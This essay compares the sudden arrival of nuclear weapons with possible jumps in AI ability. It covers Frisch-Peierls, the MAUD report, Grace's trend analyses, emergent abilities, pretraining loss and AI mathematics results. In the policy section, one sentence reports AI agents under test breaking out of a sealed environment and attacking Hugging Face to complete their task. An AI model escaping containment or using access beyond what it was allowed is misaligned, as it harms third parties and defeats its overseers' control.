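A cheap experiment showed that fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Teams in Paris and New York soon estimated 3.5 and 2 neutrons per fission, respectively, while the correct figure is about 2.5.

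This outcome doesn't prove that Fermi's estimate was bad, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If another physicist had said 50%, the result would favour that estimate over Fermi's by only five to one. Rabi's objection was about how to act on the estimate, and he was right, since even a 10% chance of such a weapon easily justified a $2,000 experiment. Fermi evidently thought the question worth testing too, as he had set up his own experiment.

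The French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission appeared in print on 22 April, and governments responded within days. By 26 April a British minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium, and on 29 April a conference in Berlin decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany.

Most physicists nevertheless doubted that anyone could build a bomb soon. Bohr had realised that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and he thought that separating enough of it would take an entire country's efforts. A bomb needed a chain reaction, a way to make the reaction fast enough to explode, a way to separate the uranium-235, and a government willing to pay. A physicist who gave each of these four conditions even odds, assuming the earlier ones were met, would have put the chance of a bomb at about 6%.

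Frisch and another refugee in Britain, Rudolf Peierls, changed this assessment with a short calculation. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass in the autumn of 1939, but, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the constants only roughly. A few months later Frisch asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235.

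Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, began with how far a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. This distance is

λ = 1 / (n × σ),

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ, the cross-section, is the target area that each nucleus presents. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a cross-section of 10^−23 square centimetres, which gives 2.6 centimetres. A sphere loses neutrons through its surface and gains them throughout its volume, so a large enough sphere gains more than it loses. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, they found that the balance tips at a radius of 0.8 λ, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere weighs about 600 grams.

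They also explained why the neutrons had to be fast. A reaction based on slow neutrons takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7, so the heat would burst the bomb after it had released little more energy than an ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, the same growth would take about four billionths of a second, and much of the energy would come out before the metal flew apart.

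Nobody had measured the cross-section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons. Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that nearly every collision would cause a fission, and their estimate of the critical mass was extremely sensitive to this assumption. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a cross-section a quarter as large would raise the critical mass 64 times, to about 38 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that their estimate was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound. The error hardly affected the decision, because an aircraft could carry 38 kilograms of uranium as well as one kilogram, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons.

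In a second, non-technical memorandum, Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as the only uncertainty and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. They were too confident about the cost, which they called "certainly not prohibitive" while admitting that they lacked the experience to estimate it. They noted that all the theoretical data they used had already been published, and warned that Germany might therefore have had the same idea. Other physicists could have raised their estimates months earlier by asking the same question about pure uranium-235.

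The British government set up a group, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. Its members began with "more skepticism than belief", but in July 1941 they concluded in *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 was practicable.

| | MAUD Committee, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | First bombs in mid-1945 |
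| Power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 20,000 tons |
| Cost | £5 million for a separation plant | $2 billion for the whole American project |

The committee's predicted date was off by about a year and a half, which is good for a machine that nobody could test on a small scale. Its cost estimate was off by a factor of about 100 at the exchange rate of the time, but the comparison is unfair because the committee priced one plant and the Americans pursued several methods at once.

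The report changed minds in Washington. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on atomicarchive.com, recounts that an American scientific review of 11 July 1941 had disappointed Vannevar Bush, who was coordinating the country's wartime research, and that a draft of the British report reached him a few days later. By 6 November, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) had told the academy's president that fission explosives might dominate military action within a few years.

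### Why the jump was so large

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons around atoms, while nuclear explosives draw on the far stronger force inside the nucleus. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy that various materials store. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium about 80 million, or some 17 million times as much. No material in the comparison falls between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one, which stores more than a thousand times as much energy per kilogram. Even a very wasteful nuclear device could therefore far outperform every chemical explosive. The first bombs delivered only about 0.03% of the energy that the same weight of uranium could in principle release, but they were still about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram of total weight.

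Grace argues that the critical mass also ruled out gradual progress from weak bombs to strong ones, because too little uranium gives no nuclear explosion at all. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, an American weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the important question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build. The 1940 memorandum suggests that it would not have been. It estimates that a one-kilogram bomb would release about 1/500 as much energy as a five-kilogram bomb, so using four-fifths less uranium would have meant losing nearly all of the power.

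Because fission was understood late, the whole advance took place within a few years. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) calculates that even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily more powerful between the discovery of fission and the first detonation, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. On this view, most of the jump comes from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and very little from the critical mass.

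Spending rose almost as abruptly as explosive power. The American military provided $6,000 for uranium research in early 1940, and the project eventually cost $2 billion. That was roughly 1% of the country's output in 1943, though it was spent over several years. About half went to pursuing several methods of enriching uranium in parallel. The money surely made the bomb arrive sooner, but it explains much less of the jump in explosive power, since any working bomb would have been enormously powerful. Grace considers it a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history. Without the war, governments might have built the same weapon more slowly and cheaply.

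### Which measure jumped

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) notes that explosive power per kilogram doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before the atomic bomb, and then more than eleven times at once. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven more would have taken about 6,000 years. The jump, from about 2 to about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, according to the fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other reasonable choices of trend give more than 3,000 years.

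The figure is so large partly because explosives had been improving slowly. If METR's time horizon for AI models rose by the same factor in one step, the jump would equal only a little over three years of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every three and a half months.

The cost of an explosion shows no such leap. AI Impacts compared prices in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
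|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, average including development and factories | $111,000 |

These numbers are weak. The estimate for the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million. The conventional figures cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones include the rest of the bomb. The MAUD Committee had expected nuclear explosives to be considerably cheaper per unit of energy than conventional ones, which may have become true only later. AI Impacts' very rough estimate for a 2013 American plan is $400 per ton.

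Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests two explanations for the missing jump in cost. The first is that people build something as soon as it is barely worth the money, so no new technology should arrive as a great bargain. Grace points out that this does not fit the bomb. Physicists generally had not thought an atomic bomb possible, so nobody had considered one in earlier years and rejected it as too expensive. The second is that progress tends to be smooth on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement.

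Air forces, however, wanted to destroy targets, and the price of explosive energy is a poor guide to the cost of doing so. By a standard rule of thumb, the area a blast flattens grows with the two-thirds power of its energy. About 250 five-ton bombs would flatten as much ground as one 20,000-ton bomb with a sixteenth of the energy, which makes the early atomic bomb look like very poor value. But those 250 bombs might need 250 aircraft and crews, which Grace thinks cost much more than the bombs. The MAUD Committee gave the saving in air effort as one of its main reasons for building the weapon, along with concentrated destruction and the effect on morale.

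The atomic bomb increased explosive power per weight by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. It brought no clear jump in energy per dollar, but probably a considerable sudden drop in the cost of destroying a city from the air. A forecaster who tracked only the price of explosives would have had no warning of the change in warfare.

### What one success says about the odds

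Leading experts can be wrong shortly before a breakthrough. To estimate how likely a dismissed idea is to work, we would need to know how many ideas eminent scientists have dismissed and how many of those later worked. Ten successes would imply a 10% chance if scientists had dismissed a hundred ideas, but a 0.1% chance if they had dismissed ten thousand. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is famous because the bomb worked, and the ten famous stories would be the same in either case.

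Optimists about atomic energy also made many mistakes. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and newspapers later claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. In 1933 a headline announced that science was ready to harness a "vast force" with particle accelerators. Atomic energy did arrive within a decade, but through nuclear fission rather than accelerators. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, repeatedly said that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter.

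Fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei, is a better comparison because the physics was sound. In 1922 the British chemist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed, though he didn't predict when this would be possible. Rutherford and two colleagues fused heavy hydrogen in 1934, five years before anyone showed that fission releases neutrons. A forecaster in 1934 could reasonably have argued that fusion would be the first practical source of nuclear energy. But the 1934 experiment used more energy than it produced, and ninety years later no power station ran on fusion.

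The history of fission is better evidence about warning time than about odds. Only about six and a half years passed between the barium result and the first nuclear explosion, and four between the MAUD report and the bombing of Hiroshima. Newspapers discussed atomic bombs throughout 1939, but by mid-1940 American physicists were withholding their results. Outsiders therefore lost access to new evidence just as the case for a bomb was becoming much stronger.

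In 1940, Frisch and Peierls also had an equation that let them calculate from a few constants whether an explosion was possible, and they knew which constant was doubtful and how to measure it. AI researchers can measure pretraining loss precisely, but they have no comparable equation for predicting from it what a model will be able to do. No established theory would have predicted, from OpenAI's loss figures alone, that one of its models would begin to produce groundbreaking mathematics. No one knows whether AI even has a critical size. However, developers can train and test smaller models before they build a large one, whereas the MAUD Committee could not test a smaller bomb first.

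Grace concludes that the shift from chemical to nuclear energy has no obvious counterpart in AI, so the bomb gives little reason to expect an equally abrupt jump there. The popular comparison between a chain reaction and self-improving AI is a separate argument, and the 7,000-year figure does not support it. I think fission is a good reason not to give a jump a probability near zero, but it offers little basis for choosing a specific higher number.

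### The analogy in policy

Szilard has become a model for people who worry about AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study by Grace. MIRI, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, published the study to check whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the risk. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the ten per cent story on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI and extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared himself to Szilard.

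That last detail comes from a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the news site Minval republished in Russian. The essay argues that nuclear controls are a poor template for AI, even though both technologies are powerful, hard to control and useful for good and ill. Inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI. Governments built nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, while private companies build AI and sell it for use in almost every industry.

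The essay also argues that the nuclear system gets too much credit. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. Admirers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up such weapons, see this as its success. But South Korea and Taiwan stopped after heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. (Kennedy's figure is another confident nuclear forecast that failed, this time because events turned out better than expected.)

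Supporters of the nuclear comparison want to borrow particular institutions. The essay describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to limit powerful AI chips to countries with strong enough domestic regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman and others favour an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither idea requires AI to resemble a bomb in every way. Belfield's depends mainly on whether governments can track chips, which are at least physical objects. The essay's history of mixed motives does not settle that question.

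A 2026 critique in War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, finds the analogy useful in places. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies make similarly consequential decisions about releasing models without having been elected. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. The article describes a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. It argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons, but that this is probably not possible.

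The same article discusses calls for a new Manhattan Project. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". When the American government committed to building the bomb, it had a British report that specified the amount of uranium, a method of separating it, a likely explosive power and a date. Some of those figures were badly wrong, but engineers had a definite target and officials knew what would count as success. A crash programme for advanced AI would have no equivalent specification, so a government could spend as much as the United States did on the bomb without knowing how close it was.

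## How steady improvement in AI models produces sudden abilities

An AI model can improve at a steady pace and still seem to gain an ability overnight. The simplest cause is that many tasks fail if any one of their steps fails. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model gets each of them right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of completing the task is

p^100.

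If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the task about 0.003% of the time, or once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% reliability per step, it completes the task 37% of the time. Anyone who looked only at finished tasks would think the model had suddenly learned to do them, even though its reliability at each step had risen by just nine percentage points.

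In the table below, a model makes half as many errors per step each year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success at 10 steps | At 100 steps | At 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 4% |

In the first year, the model has almost no chance of completing the 100-step task, but by year four it succeeds more often than not. The longest task it completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, so that length grows from about 7 steps to about 220. METR's time horizon applies the same idea to minutes instead of steps. The horizon doubles smoothly every year, but someone waiting for one particular task sees a jump.

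The example assumes that every mistake makes the task fail. A model that makes just as many mistakes but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them goes from 90% reliability to 99%, a larger gain than three years of progress in the table. Todd reports a common view that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because the planning and error-correction skills needed for multiweek tasks should carry over to multimonth ones. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a multiweek feature is not necessarily ready to guide a project lasting years.

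Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps most where a computer can check which attempt is correct, as with a formal mathematical proof.

Real models don't fit the simple formula well. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal error, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Tasks of equal length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so a steadily improving model should gain abilities one after another over a long period. An abrupt change across a whole field needs another explanation, such as the fixing of a weakness that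 affected many of the field's tasks.

### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the paper's charts, scores typically stay near zero or near random guessing, then rise steeply. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit addition and similar sum wrong, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better.

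Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steep rises came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two marking schemes. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rated the correct option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's progress became smooth. They also made image-processing networks seem to have emergent abilities by marking them harshly enough.

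As in the 100-step example, a long number is right only if every digit is right. The finding explains the shape of many curves, but the abilities are still real, since a sum with one wrong digit is usually useless. The finding also helps forecasters less than it seems to, because they can use a smooth measure to predict an ability only if they know which measure to follow and what level will be enough.

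Later work found that some abilities still appear only past a threshold when tests are scored with continuous measures, which can give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for every size, and then they improved. Developers can predict a large model's loss fairly well from small experiments, but predicting what the model will be able to do at that loss is harder.

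### OpenAI's loss record

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how hard this is. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, matched levels of loss on OpenAI's own code with the abilities that appeared there:

| Pretraining loss | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
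| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

The differences look small because loss is an average per token, but their effects multiply over many tokens. If the logarithms are natural, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of correct code a probability about three million times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does. The first model isn't three million times better at programming, because different pieces of code can do the same job, but a small change per token can still matter a great deal over a long answer.

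Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, so it is hard to judge how much a given drop means. If that floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15%. Pachocki expects reductions in loss to shrink near the floor while each small reduction brings a larger leap in intelligence. A chart of loss could therefore level off just as abilities were changing fastest.

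Abilities can also jump while loss stays flat. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this point when he published his own company's loss curve in December. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) gives his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

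| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most. This matters for any proposal to limit AI by its loss. It also matters for forecasting, because someone who tracked only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

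### The break in early 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the company's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an additional internal model.

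A company at 0.76 would need about three years to reach Pachocki's next window at the older pace, but only five or six months at the newer one. Forecasts of the date therefore depend heavily on whether the newer pace continues, and forecasters still wouldn't know what would happen when the loss reached that window.

The 2026 drop in loss looks like a jump compared with the trend since 2022. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, so most of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came within about a year. At the trend rate of 0.022 a year, that fall would have taken almost seven years, so the drop put OpenAI roughly six years ahead of the trend. But the trend may be a poor standard, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out no more than about a year apart and differed by 0.08. If loss had kept falling that fast, it would have reached about 0.62 by November 2026, and by that standard OpenAI is behind schedule.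 That rate is surely too fast to expect, since loss usually gets harder to reduce as it falls, but some of the apparent jump is probably a recovery from a long stall.

A LessWrong user argues for this reading in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break in METR's chart falls at about the same time. The user suggests that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. The user doesn't claim to be certain, only that METR should have treated this as the default explanation. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. If so, the steep line may flatten once the backlog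 of research is used up.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o, and the company's figures may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new ones covered 5% more text on average, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. The switch could have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the early trend line too flat. It can't explain why loss fell so much in 2026, two years later, so it would cast more doubt on the factor of seven than on the claim that progress sped up.

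Microsoft has provided a limited check on the measure. Its MAI-2 Base model, with the same tokenizer and test text, scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies may need to report loss per byte so that their models can be compared. This would remove the tokenizer problem, but a model could still look better because its training data resembled the test.

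### How to test for a break

Almost any set of points will fit some curve with a bend in it, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI therefore tested how well different curves predicted data they had not seen. In April 2026 its researchers compared eight:

- a straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that may bend once, if the data justify it
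- a line that steepens slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date

They applied each to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from the WeirdML coding problems.

The method is called expanding-window validation. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models only and measured its errors on later ones. They then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process until the data ran out. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which penalises a curve that fits past data closely but predicts poorly. They also checked whether dropping individual points or short stretches of data changed which curve ranked first.

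Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three measures other than WeirdML. They can be written as

non-reasoning score = a + b × t

reasoning score = c + d × t,

where t is time. The vertical gap between the lines when reasoning models arrived is a one-off jump, and the ratio d / b is the acceleration. Epoch AI found both, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, but that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

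The test is good evidence that progress sped up on these three measures, but much weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well and imply quite different futures. The curve that predicted best also relies on a distinction that became obvious only after the change. Before the first reasoning model, there were no data points for the second line, so a forecaster could have allowed for a break but could not have estimated its size from the data.

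The speed-up may also cover fewer skills than it appears to, because all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Its size also varies between measures. Progress on Epoch AI's own index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%.

A single company can cause a break in the overall frontier. Commenting on METR's study of Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Because Anthropic then caught up with the frontier, a reader could easily think AI as a whole had sped up twice and was moving four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suggests that the second break could be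 the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic. If so, each company may have its own break, and we shouldn't extrapolate from the leader's latest one to the whole field.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was a jump on some measures and an ordinary advance on others. Epoch AI's June 2026 review put the model about seven months ahead of the cybersecurity trend. It found a clear gain in exploiting software flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The 100-step example may explain part of this difference, because an attack often has to get through several defences in a row. A modest improvement at each stage can turn partial successes into a working attack.

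Whether Mythos was a jump in general ability depended on which models it was compared with. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, while outside analysts estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks and agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps. But a reader pointed out that both results came from the same data. The outside analysts had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, which let them compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so Mythos could be a leap for the company without being one for the industry.

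Todd considered four explanations for the apparent speed-up:

- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals
- an unusually large increase in training compute, which the model's fivefold higher price hinted at
- general skills that made long tasks much easier
- AI making Anthropic's researchers more productive

Todd found the first two most plausible. Kaplan has since disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less. This makes size a weaker explanation for Anthropic's progress over the year, though Mythos could be an exception.

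Todd also said that Mythos's time horizon at 80% success would help settle the matter. It should be about six hours, compared with about one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, if Mythos fitted the usual relation between Anthropic's index and METR's tasks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the figure on METR's chart is four hours, which is a large gain in two months but smaller than the index implied. The 50% horizon would have been little help, because Todd expected it to be around 40 hours and METR's longest task took 30.

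Even before Mythos, METR's measurements were too imprecise to detect a jump of a few months. Its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every three and a half months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

METR's study of Anthropic had already ruled out a one-off jump with no acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. This is an informal reading of a few points, but it illustrates a common problem. The more of the rise an analyst assigns to a one-off jump, the less is left for acceleration, and only the acceleration affects forecasts of the next model.

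### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of a sudden change. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In January 2026, Alberto recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, described current models as performing at about the level of a contest problem. By May this was out of date, because an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

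In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems. In October OpenAI released results on 372 more. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. At the earlier rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so this was a jump of over 33 years. That is far beyond the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial, and more than fifty times the lead that Epoch AI measured for Mythos in hacking.

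The count treats all problems in the top 100 as equal and measures published solutions rather than mathematical ability. But easy counterexamples don't account for most of the solutions. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

OpenAI's October release shows how a modest success rate can produce hundreds of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model and got 372 results, a success rate of roughly 9%. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. Even if each failure had cost $1,000, the total would have been about $4 million. A model with a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about four results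 from the same list, and few people outside mathematics would have noticed.

Part of the jump came from people asking models to try the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz notes that two models already in use, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, could also prove one of the ten August results, the existence of non-sofic groups. Mowshowitz calls this an overhang of proofs, meaning that models could have found them before anyone tried. The comparison slightly favors the older models, because someone who knows that AI has solved a problem also knows that it is worth trying. OpenAI had attempted other major problems and failed. Still, if an ability can go unnoticed in this way, the date of a public jump depends partly on when someone tested for it.

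It is less certain that lower loss caused the change. Pachocki says the results came once OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but Mowshowitz points out that nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time. Kaplan's figures strengthen this objection, since o1 and o3 gained so much from later training. To separate the effects of lower loss and later training, a company would have to give the same later training to base models with different losses and test them on the same problems. Forecasters would learn more from one such experiment than from several new points on the loss curve.

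Records of actual discoveries are harder to dismiss as artefacts of a test. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for signs of acceleration in public data on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such data lag behind the models because people need time to use a new ability and publish the results. A study from mid-August could not have included the October release or the Riemann proof, so even a careful analysis can be out of date within weeks of a jump.

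### Slower gains at work

Naam uses data from inside AI companies to support the objection that benchmarks overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faulty tools. It also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

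Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, and a constant difference between experts and generalists wouldn't explain why the gap is growing. Long and messy tasks also contain more steps at which a model can fail, including some that a benchmark leaves out, such as working out what a colleague wants. The 100-step example therefore partly supports Naam, since a model can be very reliable on the steps a test covers and still fail on one the test omits.

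The best reply is METR's finding, summarised by Zvi, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. Naam's evidence doesn't refute this, because it is about how long a task people can hand over, while METR's estimate is about how fast models improve on an index of tests. Both can be right if models are improving quickly at skills that office work only partly requires. The mathematics results are a stronger answer to the general claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work, because they involved problems that professionals had wanted to solve for decades, although these were unusually well defined and easy to check.

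How people use the models could also partly explain the growing gap. Staff who trust a new model may give it vaguer and harder jobs than they gave the old one, which would hold down its success rate even if the model had improved. OpenAI or Google could test this by giving a fixed set of messy internal tasks to each new model and its predecessors. If Naam is right, the newer models would do only a little better on them.

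## When AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If a better model speeds up this research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up the research again. An intelligence explosion is a period when this feedback is strong enough to fit years of advances into months. People who expect one have long disagreed about whether it would begin with a jump.

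### Criticality or a steep slope

In a 2008 argument quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would break with every earlier trend. Once improvements feed back into the improver, he expected them either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", which he compared to uranium reaching critical mass. He thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be just strong enough to keep growth moderate.

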